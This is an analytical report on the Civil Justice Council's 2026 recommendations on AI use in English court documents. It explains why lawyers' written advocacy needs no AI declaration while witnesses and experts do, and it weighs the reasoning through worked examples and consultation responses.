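# The Civil Justice Council's 2026 decision not to require lawyers to declare AI use in written advocacy

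## Who writes court documents in England and what duties bind them

On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in preparing court documents. It recommended that witnesses of fact and experts make declarations about AI, but recommended no general declaration for documents in which lawyers put a client's case. The Council concluded that lawyers should remain responsible for the accuracy and reliability of those documents under their existing professional obligations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026).

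### The Council, the rule committee and the regulators

The Council can only advise, because the *Civil Procedure Act 1997* gives it no power to make rules. The Act requires the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, to set up the Council with members who include judges, lawyers, civil servants who help run the courts, people who know consumer affairs or the lay advice sector, and people able to represent particular kinds of litigant. The Council keeps the civil justice system under review, considers how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient, and refers proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee.

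The Civil Procedure Rule Committee makes the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern how cases run in the county court, the High Court and the civil division of the Court of Appeal. Before making or amending rules, the committee must consult anyone it considers appropriate. At least eight members must sign the rules. The Lord Chancellor may then allow or disallow them, but must give written reasons for disallowing them. Rules that are allowed go into a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, which either House of Parliament can vote to annul.

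The Council asked the committee to draft a practice direction, a published instruction that supplements the rules. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *CPRC Annual Report 2021* describes the committee's work as updating both the rules and the directions attached to them. A judge formally makes the directions. In a 2023 set of amendments that the Ministry of Justice published, the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge, made the changes under a power delegated by the Lord Chief Justice, and a junior minister approved them on the Lord Chancellor's authority.

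The institutions are separate, but their people overlap a good deal. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the Council while serving as Master of the Rolls. Sir Colin Birss chaired the working group that wrote the report, and Legal Futures, in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), described him as the incoming Master of the Rolls. A practice direction on AI could come before the judge who led the work recommending it, which probably makes approval more likely. The report changes nothing for lawyers filing documents until a practice direction is made.

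England has two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors usually deal with the client, gather the evidence and run the case, and barristers specialise in advocacy and drafting the related documents. The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, and the Legal Services Board oversees both regulators. The Civil Procedure Rules govern what happens in a case, while the regulators' codes apply to each lawyer in every case they work on. A serious breach of a code can lead to disciplinary action whatever the outcome of the case. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, describes the final report's view that the regulation of AI use should start with all three regulators, among others.

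The Council agreed to set up its working group in January 2025. The Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists eight members, including one representative of the Bar Council, the body for barristers, and one of the Law Society, the body for solicitors. The group considered whether specific rules are needed for the use of AI by legal representatives (barristers, solicitors and other authorised lawyers acting for a party) to prepare court documents. Its remit excluded the use of AI by judges and by litigants in person, who conduct a case without a lawyer. It also excluded experts' own use of AI at first, until the group asked for a wider remit.

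### Four kinds of document

The Civil Justice Council's interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, published in February 2026, defined court documents as those that people create to give to the court. It sorted them into four categories, which differ in whose words the documents contain and who vouches for the contents. One way to vouch for a document is with a statement of truth, a signed confirmation of belief that the facts in it are true.

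**Statements of case**, also called pleadings, are the formal documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence. The usual examples are the Particulars of Claim and the Defence, and the Council grouped Grounds of Appeal with them. The client supplies the facts, and the lawyer generally decides the wording and legal framing. A statement of case must carry a statement of truth. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 22* of the Civil Procedure Rules, either the party or its legal representative may sign it. CILEX, a professional body for legal executives, explains in *Signing a Statement of Truth* that a lawyer who signs must do so personally and not as the firm.

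The signature on a statement of truth verifies facts, while a reference to a decided case is a matter of law. The interim report accepted that many statements of case should not include legal submissions, but noted numerous circumstances in which they can and should include them. A pleading can therefore contain citations that its statement of truth does not verify.

Software already writes some of these documents. The interim report describes Garfield Law, a firm that uses a legal AI platform to produce simple court papers, including Particulars of Claim. A human lawyer oversees every document, and the SRA, which regulates the firm, required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards.

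**Skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents** form the second category. A skeleton argument is a written outline of a party's legal argument, which the judge reads before the hearing. It is the lawyer's own advocacy and goes to court in that lawyer's name. Most citations of authority appear in skeleton arguments, so they are the documents most at risk of citing an invented case, yet nobody formally verifies them with a statement of truth. The Council also put chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries in this category, including those agreed between the two sides. The Council thought it important to be clear about who takes professional responsibility for the document, and its proposal depended on the document bearing that person's name.

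A **witness statement** sets out the witness's own evidence. Practice Direction 32, which applies generally in the civil courts, requires it to be in the witness's own words where practicable. The witness signs the statement of truth, but a solicitor usually prepares the text, commonly by interviewing the witness and writing up the answers.

Stricter rules apply to trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and similar disputes. Under Practice Direction 57AC, a lawyer may take primary responsibility for drafting the statement, but its content must come from the record or notes of what the witness said, and a lawyer who helped prepare it must also sign a certificate. Lawyers sometimes also make witness statements of their own at an interim stage of a case, which they write and sign themselves.

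**Expert reports** give the opinion of a specialist such as a surgeon or an engineer. The report should be in the expert's own words, and the expert signs a special form of the statement of truth set out in Practice Direction 35. Experts have their own duties under the Civil Procedure Rules, and many also answer to a professional body. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

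### How a citation to a non-existent case comes about

English courts decide questions of law largely by looking to earlier decisions, so a lawyer arguing a point normally cites the cases that support it. A fictitious citation refers to a case, statute or passage that does not exist. Most recent examples come from an AI error usually called hallucination. The Council used the term for case citations, references to legislation or articles, and text that look real but that an AI system has made up.

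The error follows from how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text. It builds an answer a small piece at a time, predicting which pieces are likely to come next from the words so far and the patterns it learned from a vast body of writing. Case citations follow a very regular pattern: two names with a "v" between them, a year, an abbreviation for a court or a series of law reports, and a number. A model trained on many thousands of these can generate a new one in perfect form, but nothing in the prediction process checks whether a court ever gave such a judgment.

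The surrounding detail tends to be convincing for the same reason. Suppose a lawyer asks for authority that a council must house a homeless applicant while a review is pending. The model is likely to produce a case with a London borough as defendant, heard in the court that usually hears such claims, with a ruling that answers the question exactly, which real authorities often don't. Connecting the model to a database of judgments makes it less likely to invent cases, but it can still misquote a real case or credit it with a ruling that the judge never made. A judge reading the skeleton argument will often see nothing wrong, so somebody has to look the case up and read it.

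### The duties lawyers already owe

The interim report cited three rules in the barristers' code and three paragraphs in the solicitors' code as the existing protection against this. None of the six mentions AI.

Part 2 of the Bar Standards Board's handbook sets out the rules for barristers. Under rule rC3, a barrister owes the court a duty to act with independence in the interests of justice, and this duty overrides any inconsistent obligation except one under the criminal law. The barrister must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court or attempt to, and must take reasonable steps to avoid wasting the court's time and to ensure that it has all the relevant decisions and legislation before it, including any that hurt the client's case. Under rule rC6, the duty not to mislead forbids any submission or other statement that the barrister knows, or has been told in instructions, is untrue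 or misleading, and restricts putting forward witness statements of that kind.

Rule rC9, on honesty and integrity, forbids barristers from knowingly or recklessly misleading anyone. It also forbids them from drafting a statement of case, witness statement or other document containing facts that the client's instructions do not support, or a contention that the barrister does not consider properly arguable. The ban on misleading the court in rC3 applies only to a barrister acting as an advocate, but rC9 also covers one who drafts a pleading and never appears at the hearing.

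The SRA's code of conduct imposes similar duties on solicitors. Paragraph 1.4 forbids them to mislead or attempt to mislead clients, the court or others, whether by their own acts or omissions or by allowing or being complicit in someone else's. Paragraph 2.4 limits them to statements and submissions that are properly arguable. Paragraph 2.7 requires them to draw the court's attention to cases and statutory provisions that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome. Solicitors are personally accountable for complying with the code, and those who supervise others remain accountable for the work done through them.

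The Council said that any legal representative who presents and relies on a document containing an invented case breaches the existing duties, though the wording of the rules makes this a little less simple. The requirement that a point be properly arguable catches only some examples, since a lawyer can support a respectable argument with a case that does not exist. The other examples depend on the duty not to mislead, which for barristers turns on state of mind. A barrister who knows the case is false plainly breaches it. For one who never checked, the question is whether they were reckless, which the Bar Standards Board explains as not caring whether something is true or false. Its guidance also treats barristers as knowingly misleading the court if they mislead it by accident, realise later and fail to correct it.

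The core duty to provide a competent standard of work is probably a better fit for a barrister who was careless but not reckless, perhaps by trusting a colleague's summary. The Council did not list that duty among its references. Paragraph 1.4 of the solicitors' code omits the words "knowingly or recklessly", so on its face it covers more conduct. The High Court discussed the obligations of both professions, and its own powers to punish breaches, in the 2025 case of *Ayinde*.

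The six provisions also do not require lawyers to disclose how they produced a document. The judiciary took the same position in guidance it issued to judges in October 2025, which the interim report quotes. It advised that lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, though this depends on context. Until the profession is familiar with the technology, however, judges may at times need to ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have independently verified AI-assisted research.

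Witnesses of fact owe none of these professional duties, and experts owe different ones. Litigants in person must not knowingly mislead the court, but no regulator enforces that duty. The Council wrote in its interim report that judges know they can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but cannot rely in the same way on legal submissions from someone without a lawyer.

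## What the final report of October 2026 decided

In its final report, the Council left lawyers' written advocacy subject to their existing professional duties. The report made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer. In those about statements of case and skeleton arguments, the Council either rejected a possible new requirement or asked the regulators and the rule committee to explain the existing ones better.

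### The requirements the Council turned down

The Council recommended no general requirement to declare AI use in written advocacy, however much AI was used. Neither a barrister who asks a chatbot for a better opening sentence nor one who has it write the whole skeleton argument would have to mention AI when filing the document. Garfield Law could also file the Particulars of Claim that its software drafts without a declaration.

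The working group also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify the AI tools they have used. A judge would learn fairly little from a product's name, because a lawyer can use the same product to check spelling or to compose an argument.

Carolino reports that the Council also did not recommend making parties apply for the court's permission before they use AI to prepare material for a civil case. A party already needs permission to rely on an expert's report, but a similar rule for advocacy would be awkward to operate. Particulars of Claim, for example, are usually among the first documents in a case, and a lawyer drafts them before any judge has dealt with it.

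According to Local Government Lawyer, the Council declined to recommend a *general* duty to declare AI use or name the tools. A judge who doubts a particular citation can still ask the lawyer to confirm that they checked it, as the judicial guidance of October 2025 envisages, and the lawyer must answer truthfully. The recommendation therefore gives lawyers no right to conceal their use of AI from a court that asks about it.

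Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* also reported a February condition that the document bear the responsible lawyer's name. It is less certain whether the final report kept this condition. Legal Futures described it again in October and wrote that the final report "maintained that position", which suggests that it did. Local Government Lawyer set out the October recommendation without mentioning a name. The Council probably still expects a name on the document, but the press accounts do not establish that it made the name a formal precondition.

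The point matters little for skeleton arguments, which already go to court in the advocate's name, but more for a statement of case whose statement of truth the client has signed. A chronology agreed by two legal teams may carry nobody's name, and an AI system can get a date wrong as easily as it can invent a case. If the condition is firm, somebody would have to put their name to the chronology, or the rule committee would have to decide what declaration it needs.

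### What the Council recommended in place of a declaration

The Council's alternative to requiring declarations begins with "legal representatives and their professional regulators", as quoted by Legal Futures. It wants the regulators to consider joint guidance and to make sure that professional training covers the responsible use of AI.

Joint guidance makes practical sense because a solicitor and a barrister often work on the same document. The solicitor might use AI to produce a research note, and the barrister might then copy its citations into a skeleton argument. If the two regulators gave different instructions about who checks the citations, each lawyer could assume that the other had checked them.

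The recommendation is softly worded, however. The regulators "should explore the possibility of" joint guidance, so they could comply without issuing any. The part about training extends to "any future" compulsory ethics training, so it partly depends on a requirement that the regulators may never introduce. The Council cannot direct the regulators, but it could have asked them more firmly for guidance.

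The report is more definite in recommending that the rule committee draft a practice direction that takes a "functional, risk-based approach to AI use". A functional approach is based on what AI did to a document, largely regardless of which product did it. Local Government Lawyer describes the focus as whether AI generated or influenced the document's substantive content, and the risk this poses to the integrity of the proceedings and the administration of justice. An AI system that corrects the spelling in a skeleton argument is unlikely to mislead a judge, but the same system can easily do so if the lawyer asks it to find supporting cases. A rule based on this distinction can treat the two uses differently, and the committee need not rewrite it whenever a company releases a new product.

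The Council did not apply this approach strictly to advocacy. If it had, it might have required a declaration in the riskiest cases, such as when an AI system writes an entire skeleton argument and so plainly generates its substantive content. It relied instead on the lawyer's duty to check what the system wrote, so its scheme depends on who is responsible for a document as well as on how AI was used to produce it.

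For lawyers, the practice direction would "consolidate and clarify" the court's existing approach to the accuracy of what they file, their checks on it and their responsibility for it. It would also explain the existing sanctions for misusing AI, and the Council did not ask for new ones. The High Court listed its powers in *Ayinde*, and they include costs orders, referral to a regulator and proceedings for contempt of court.

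Little of this would be new law. At present, lawyers have to piece the rules together from the professional codes, several judgments and guidance that the judiciary wrote for judges. A practice direction would put them in one place, alongside the other rules that every litigator uses. A lawyer who filed an invented case could then hardly claim not to have known they had to check it, though judges would find the invented case no easier to spot.

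The Council's recommendation, as Legal Futures and Carolino report it, lets the committee decide how specific to be. Simply telling lawyers to verify what AI produces would add almost nothing to the professional codes. The courts would have a much clearer standard to apply if the committee told lawyers to find every cited judgment in a law report or an official database and to read the passage they rely on.

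The practice direction should also give guidance on particular uses of AI, including for preparing witness statements and for disclosure, the stage at which each side tells the other which relevant documents it holds. Lawyers often use software to sort very large collections of documents for disclosure. The guidance on disclosure will have to wait for a separate working group, which is considering changes to Practice Direction 57AD, the disclosure rules for the Business and Property Courts.

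### The declarations for witnesses and experts

A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the "substantive content" of the statement. The working group wanted to protect the integrity of the evidence and ensure that witnesses give it in their own words. It stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself, and Carolino notes that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. A witness whose solicitor used AI to transcribe an interview could still make the declaration, as long as the software did not affect the statement's substance.

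Signing the declaration means denying that AI shaped the witness statement. A witness whose statement AI did shape could not truthfully sign, and the press accounts describe no alternative form. Without one, the solicitor would have to prepare the statement again. Anyone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing the facts in it already risks contempt proceedings. Whether a false AI declaration carries the same risk will depend on how the committee words the declaration and whether it becomes part of the statement of truth.

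A statement that a lawyer prepares and signs themselves would need no declaration unless the lawyer is giving it as a witness of fact. A solicitor who describes a meeting at which the parties agreed a contract would clearly be such a witness. A solicitor who explains to the court why the client missed a deadline is harder to classify, because that explanation is also an account of events. The committee will need to define when a lawyer counts as a witness of fact.

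The wording changed between February and October. The interim version, as quoted by the Law Gazette, was a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the statement's content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The October version is shorter and probably broader, because AI can influence a statement without doing any of those five things, for example by suggesting questions for the solicitor to ask the witness.

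An expert could use AI to generate or influence the substance of a report, but would have to disclose that use in enough detail for the court and the opposing parties to test the evidence. The Council appears to accept that AI can properly help form an expert's opinion, but not a witness's recollection. Carolino reports that the Council based the recommendation on transparency and fairness between the parties.

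Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who was the working group's deputy chair, expects that an expert's declaration may set out the method the expert used and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She expects it to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

The Council seems to have narrowed its proposal on experts since February. The interim version, as the Law Gazette quoted it, would have made experts explain any use of AI beyond transcription and other administrative work. Under the October version, the duty applies only when AI affects the substance. An expert who asks a chatbot to shorten long sentences has arguably gone beyond administrative work, but would probably have nothing to declare if the meaning stays the same.

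### One case with three documents

Suppose these recommendations are in force and a homeowner is suing a builder because her new extension has begun to crack. She says the builder ignored her warning about soft ground. Her side uses the same AI system to help with a skeleton argument, a witness statement and an expert report.

Her barrister asks the system to find cases on a builder's liability for inadequate foundations and draft a skeleton argument around them. It produces twelve pages that cite nine cases. The barrister would not have to say anything about AI. She puts her name on the document, and before filing it she has to find each of the nine judgments and read enough to confirm that it supports the point it is cited for.

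Suppose that one of the nine authorities does not exist. If the barrister notices and removes it, the court never learns that AI was involved or that it made a mistake. If she misses it, she has broken no rule about declarations, but she has put a false authority before the court and may face sanctions for that. She is equally responsible for how the skeleton argument presents the evidence, including any passage she leaves in where the AI system overstates the engineer's conclusions.

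The homeowner's witness statement begins as a recorded interview with her solicitor. If the AI system only transcribes the recording and the solicitor writes the statement from the transcript, the homeowner can declare that AI did not generate or influence the statement's substance.

The position changes if the solicitor tells the system to turn the transcript into a polished statement. In the interview, the homeowner said she thought she had mentioned the ground to the builder at some point in the spring. In the system's draft, she warned him in April that the ground was unsafe. The system has given her vague memory a definite date and turned a passing remark into a warning, so she could not truthfully make the declaration. Correcting that sentence might not be enough, because the system also chose the wording and emphasis of the rest of the statement. The solicitor would do better to start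 again from the transcript.

The answer is less obvious if the solicitor uses AI to summarise 400 emails between the homeowner and the builder, then plans the interview from the summary. Every word of the statement comes from the homeowner, but the summary may have determined which events she talked about, so it is unclear whether AI "influenced" the substance. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported this worry among lawyers, who said that even routine preparation and research might fall within the proposed safeguards.

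Another difficulty is that the homeowner never used the software, so she can declare only what her solicitor tells her about how the firm prepared the draft. According to Legal Futures, the Council proposed in February that litigators should make the declaration for trial witness statements. In October, both Legal Futures and Carolino described a declaration by the witness. Unless the practice direction also requires solicitors to tell witnesses how the firm used AI, some witnesses will sign in good faith without knowing.

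The last document is a structural engineer's report. He gives the AI system six months of readings from gauges fixed across the cracks and asks it to look for a pattern. It finds that the cracks widen after heavy rain, and he relies on this to conclude that the foundations are too shallow for the soil. He would have to declare the use of AI because it influenced the substance of his opinion.

In a useful declaration, the engineer would state that he used AI to analyse the readings, explain how he checked the result and confirm that the method suited this kind of data. He would not normally have to name the product. The builder's lawyers could then ask their own expert to repeat the analysis and could cross-examine the engineer about it. If he had only dictated his report to transcription software, he would have nothing to declare.

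The barrister may therefore have relied on AI more heavily than anyone else in the case, yet she would be the only one to file a document without a statement about AI use. The builder's lawyers can look up her citations, but they cannot cross-examine her on how she found them.

### Events since publication

The recommendations would be implemented by different routes and could take effect at different times. The material for lawyers would go in a practice direction. Carolino reports that, for experts, the Council recommended amending the Civil Procedure Rules, which requires a statutory instrument. The Council also wants material on AI added to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts in civil claims.

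Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino gave no date for a draft practice direction, and none reported that the regulators had agreed to issue joint guidance. The Council did describe work on litigants in person as urgent.

The most notable development since publication was Smith's keynote speech in November 2026 at an expert witness conference in Westminster run by the training company Bond Solon. According to So, Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing their use of AI immediately, without waiting for a rule. She warned that experts who failed to disclose it properly could face searching questions in cross-examination.

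She also advised experts who receive instructions to check first whether intellectual property, data protection or regulatory requirements prevent them from using AI in the case. If they intend to use it, they should discuss this with their instructing solicitors, even when the instructions do not mention AI.

Smith's advice goes somewhat further than the Council's recommendation. The proposed rule, as So describes it, would apply where AI produced or informed a significant part of a report, while Smith warned about tools that might "directly or even indirectly" generate or influence the evidence. Her speech is not binding, but a cautious expert will probably follow the wider version, since she helped to lead the working group and is a judge in the courts where many experts appear.

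Smith told the conference that AI had not changed experts' duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence. The Council likewise treats lawyers' existing duties as sufficient, but Smith and the Council both concluded that experts also need to disclose their use of AI. So we cannot tell whether someone should make a declaration just from the fact that their duties are unchanged. Smith was particularly concerned that experts might hand over their independent judgment to an AI system, which a reader cannot detect by looking up a reference.

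The Family Court case *Cornwall Council v M* had recently shown the risk. An independent social worker acting as an expert used the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the child, and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence much weight. The Civil Procedure Rules do not govern family cases, so the Council's proposed declaration would not have applied. The judge was able to discount the evidence without a declaration, but earlier disclosure might have given the parties time to replace it.

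Early reaction to the final report has focused more on witnesses and experts than on the decision about advocacy. Vos, the Council's chair, said that its approach "maintains professional responsibility" and adds safeguards where they are needed. He was explaining the Council's thinking, so his remark does not show how the profession received the decision. The complaint that Law360 reported about the meaning of "influencing" concerns only witness evidence, and a lawyer would not have to decide whether AI had influenced a skeleton argument.

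## The reasons for relying on existing duties, and how the consultation tested them

The Council set out most of its reasoning in its interim report of February 2026. Its case for not requiring lawyers to declare AI use in written advocacy takes up only a few short paragraphs, which it presented as initial thinking and invited comments on.

### The February proposal

Under the Civil Justice Council's proposal, there was "no need for any (further) rules" about statements of case produced with the help of AI, as long as the document bore "the name of the legal representative who is taking professional responsibility" for it. The Council proposed almost the same for skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents. Skeleton arguments carry no statement of truth, but the Council thought this made no difference as long as it was clear who was responsible.

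The Council also offered an alternative for both groups of documents, "a specific declaration to make clear if the legal representative has used AI". It asked anyone who preferred this to say which uses of AI the declaration should cover.

A judge who reads such a declaration learns that AI played some part in a document, but not whether anyone checked the result. Some courts abroad require lawyers to certify that they have verified their citations. The Council described several of those rules in the interim report but did not offer consultees a certificate of checking as an option. The omission matters because several of the Council's reasons are strong objections to a declaration of use but much weaker ones to a certificate.

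### The lawyer who answers for the document

The Civil Justice Council's main reason was that regulated lawyers are already responsible for what their documents contain. It was "not convinced" that they also needed to disclose their use of AI. The Bar Council, which represents nearly 18,000 barristers, agreed in its consultation response, arguing that barristers must verify a document's accuracy whether they, a colleague or software drafted it.

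The official advice to judges rests on the same assumption. The Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that lawyers have used some kinds of AI for years without difficulty. Its example is technology assisted review, in which software learns from how a lawyer sorts sample documents and then finds similar ones in a much larger collection. It says that lawyers must ensure that what they put before the court is accurate and appropriate, and that those who use AI responsibly normally have no reason to mention it. The guidance does not list when they should.

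Normally, therefore, a lawyer does not mention using AI and the judge does not ask about it. Until the profession gets used to the technology, judges may ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked AI-assisted research. The judiciary applies much the same standard to judges, who are personally responsible for material produced in their name and generally need not describe the research behind a judgment.

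A judge needs some reason to ask a question. The guidance lists several signs of AI-produced work, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, the two sides citing different bodies of case law on the same issue, persuasive prose with obvious errors of substance, and a prompt left in the text. Most of these are signs of a careless user or a weak system. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, and in a fluent skeleton argument with one invented authority, the only sign may be an unfamiliar case name.

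An AI declaration would tell the judge and the opponent where to look for errors. When the Council discussed litigants in person, it accepted that a declaration might "at least alert the court to the possibility" that the material was inaccurate or fictitious, though some litigants would ignore the requirement. An invented case misleads a judge in the same way whoever files it, but the Council treated lawyers differently because it thought judges could rely on lawyers' professional duties.

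The Bar Council supported that conclusion, but its answer to a different question contained an argument against it. It wrote that judges could not always be confident that the people appearing before them, including lawyers, understood AI, so it wanted at least some rules, practice directions or guidance. Yet it also wrote that the court should be able to assume that barristers had followed professional guidance on AI. A court may be entitled to assume this, but the assumption gives little protection against a barrister who does not understand how the software can go wrong.

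Another argument for a declaration is that lawyers who have to confirm in writing that every authority exists may look the authorities up before signing. The Bar Council replied that such a declaration only records checks that lawyers already have to make. That is true, but it is also true of many certificates in litigation. The Civil Justice Council evidently thought that a signature could add something to an existing duty, because in February it proposed that solicitors should sign a declaration about AI in trial witness statements, partly to reinforce the rule that a statement must be in the witness's own words.

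Neither body cited evidence on whether signing changes what lawyers do, and a lawyer too rushed to look up nine cases may also sign the certificate without reading it. The argument still gives some support to a certificate of checking, but very little to a bare declaration that AI was used, because a lawyer can truthfully sign that without checking anything.

A harder problem is that a lawyer may sign reasoning they never worked through. Suppose a barrister asks an AI system to write an argument that a claim is out of time. She looks up every case it cites, and all of them are real and support the points made. The system may still have chosen the weaker of two arguments, or left out a decision that goes against her client. She has a duty to tell the court about that decision, but she will not find it by reading the cases the system cited.

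The Council also noted that language models reflect errors and biases in their training data, that these may be harder to identify than hallucinations, and that lawyers may pass them on without realising it. It mentioned the professional duty not to discriminate unlawfully, but proposed nothing further on the point.

One reply is that senior lawyers have always put their names to arguments that juniors worked out, and that judges assess an argument on its merits. At an oral hearing, a judge can usually find out with a few questions whether the advocate understands the argument. This safeguard is weaker when a judge decides an application on the papers, but a declaration would not help much there either, since the judge could not learn from it whether the barrister had thought about what the AI wrote.

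### Garfield Law as a test of the argument

The Council cited Garfield Law, which it said "could be called an AI law firm", as an example of responsibility remaining in place despite heavy use of AI. A declaration of AI use would add almost nothing in this case, because the firm would put the same sentence on every document and anyone who knew the firm would already know that it used AI.

The example is less helpful for ordinary firms because the SRA knew what Garfield Law intended to do and set it strict guidelines. A solicitor who uses a chatbot has the same general professional duties, but the regulator has not examined that solicitor's system or how they check its output. Garfield Law therefore shows that existing duties can work when a regulator adds conditions designed for a particular use of AI, but it is weaker evidence that the duties are enough without those conditions.

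Garfield Law also shows that a court or regulator can know exactly which software a lawyer uses and still hold the lawyer responsible. That is a fairly good answer to the Council's later worry that naming a tool might make it less clear who is responsible.

### AI inside ordinary legal software

The Council believed that "we are rapidly approaching a point" where it might be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, because suppliers are building it into legal tools. A barrister's research service may summarise a judgment, her word processor may suggest the end of a sentence, and her email program may condense a solicitor's instructions. She may not know which of these features use AI.

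The Bar Council took the argument further, seeing "no principled basis" for requiring lawyers to disclose AI-assisted research when they do not have to disclose their use of established research services such as Westlaw and Practical Law. Those services increasingly include AI functions.

As AI spreads, a judge can also learn less from a declaration, because more of the lawyers making one will have used AI carefully. In a hypothetical batch of 100 skeleton arguments, five contain a case invented by AI. If 20 of the lawyers used AI and all 20 declare it, one declared document in four contains an invented case, and the judge would do well to examine those 20 first. If 90 lawyers used AI and declared it, the proportion falls to one in 18, which is hardly better than the one in 20 the judge would find by picking documents at random.

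This arithmetic is a good answer to the claim that a declaration shows the judge where to look, at least if the declaration covers every use of AI. A narrower declaration, required only of lawyers who had asked AI to write the argument or suggest authorities, would stay useful for longer because the judge would have fewer documents to examine and more reason to examine them.

A narrower rule is workable only if lawyers can tell these uses apart. The Bar Council itself identified a "material distinction" between AI tools that generate content, including invented authorities, and tools that merely retrieve it. Most lawyers know whether they asked a system to write a paragraph. Products that do both are harder to classify, such as a research service that finds ten real judgments and then writes a memorandum about them. The Council's point about integrated software is persuasive against a general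 declaration, but it does not rule out one confined to drafting.

### Which uses would count

Anyone drafting an AI declaration has to decide which uses it covers, and the Council gave three examples: writing text that sets out evidence or assertions of fact, doing administrative work, and finding legal sources and generating legal argument. It saw no need to regulate administrative work, by which it meant correcting spelling or grammar, transcription, accessibility, formatting and other tasks that create no substantive content.

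The Council wrote that the working group had "different views" about legal research software that uses AI, even where its results might end up in a skeleton argument. It did not say who held which view or why. It later asked consultees whether they agreed with a distinction between evidence of fact and the product of legal research.

That disagreement matters because research is an obvious way for an invented case to get into a document. If a declaration excluded research, a barrister could take a fictitious citation from an AI system, write the surrounding argument herself and have nothing to declare. If it included research, lawyers would soon have to put a declaration on most skeleton arguments. The division within the group probably made it easier to agree on the simpler proposal of requiring no declaration.

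The Bar Council's fallback positions show how much the effect of a declaration depends on how it is defined. If the Civil Justice Council required a declaration for statements of case, the Bar Council wanted it limited to AI-generated text that set out evidence or assertions of fact. That would cover an AI-written account of how an accident happened, but not an invented judgment cited in the same document. For skeleton arguments, it thought a list of the types or uses of AI would be unhelpful and burdensome. It instead suggested a statement modelled on the one in New South Wales, in which lawyers who have used AI confirm that their references exist, are accurate and are relevant.

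The October declaration for witnesses has a similar problem. Law360 reported uncertainty over its use of the word "influenced". On a narrow reading, AI influences a document only if some of the AI's words or ideas remain in the text. A wider reading covers any change AI makes to what the document asserts, even if a person rewrote every sentence. The widest covers any use of AI that made the document different from what it would otherwise have been, including background reading that affected the questions a solicitor asked.

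The widest reading would cover almost everything if it were applied to advocacy. Suppose a barrister asks a chatbot for the five best objections to her argument, dismisses four as hopeless and answers the fifth in her own words. Her skeleton argument contains none of the chatbot's wording, but she would not have written one of its paragraphs without the chatbot. Even the order in which an AI-assisted database lists search results could count, because it affects which cases she reads. The confusion over witness statements is therefore good evidence that a similar declaration for advocacy would be hard to apply.

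This uncertainty cannot be a complete reason for having no declaration, because the Council still recommended this wording for witnesses and experts. For evidence, it must have thought the benefit outweighed the uncertainty. To decide against a declaration for advocacy, it also had to believe the benefit there would be smaller.

A rule could avoid defining AI use by requiring the named lawyer to confirm, in every case, that they have read the authorities cited, whether these came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The Civil Justice Council's stated concern was about a statement that "goes beyond an acknowledgement of professional responsibility" for the document, and this confirmation would go only slightly beyond that. Its main disadvantage is that lawyers who never use AI would have to sign it too. The Bar Council would presumably object, since it thought that further requirements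 risked duplicating existing obligations and adding complexity without materially improving protection.

### More questions and more delay

The Council was also concerned that a declaration might lead to "more questions being asked of the court and add to delays". It did not explain how, but a dispute would probably begin with a defendant's solicitor declaring that AI helped to draft the defence. The claimant's solicitor would ask which paragraphs it drafted and what prompts the firm used. The defendant would refuse, because the prompts might reveal what its lawyers think of the case, and English law generally protects such material from disclosure. The claimant would then ask a judge to order an answer, and the parties would pay for a hearing about how the defence was written before anyone had dealt with its contents.

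The interim report partly supports this fear. On AI in disclosure, the Council expected issues over whether parties must reveal their prompts, how they tested and refined them, and the sample documents they used. But it also wrote that, on anecdotal evidence, parties appeared to be cooperating, and that it knew of no dispute about AI in disclosure that had required a court to intervene. Courts have accepted technology assisted review since a 2016 decision, and parties have more reason to fight over disclosure than over how a skeleton argument was drafted, because a missing document can decide a case.

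Declarations could therefore plausibly cause delay, but the Council gave no example of this. It also did not compare the time that declarations might waste with the time that judges and opponents spend searching for cases that do not exist. A rule could reduce the risk of delay by setting a short standard wording and stating that a declaration gives the other side no right to further information, but the court would then learn less from the declaration.

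A certificate that the lawyer has checked every citation would give rise to fewer disputes than a declaration of AI use, because an opponent who doubted it could look up the cases and would have little need to know how the lawyer found them.

### Naming the tool

The Council also considered whether any declaration should name the AI product used. It thought naming the product might be desirable for transparency and could help verify that the lawyer had used a recognised and trusted model. But naming it might also lead readers to think that responsibility for the content had shifted from the lawyer to the tool, which the Council considered undesirable.

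Some lawyers might treat the name of a respected product as an excuse. The Bar Council described a similar danger with experts, who might identify where they had used AI and assume that this met their duty, without independently confirming the data or the conclusions. "Declaring that you have used AI" is separate from using it properly, in the Bar Council's view, and a rule requiring the declaration may distract people from proper use. A barrister who ticks a box about AI could make the same mistake.

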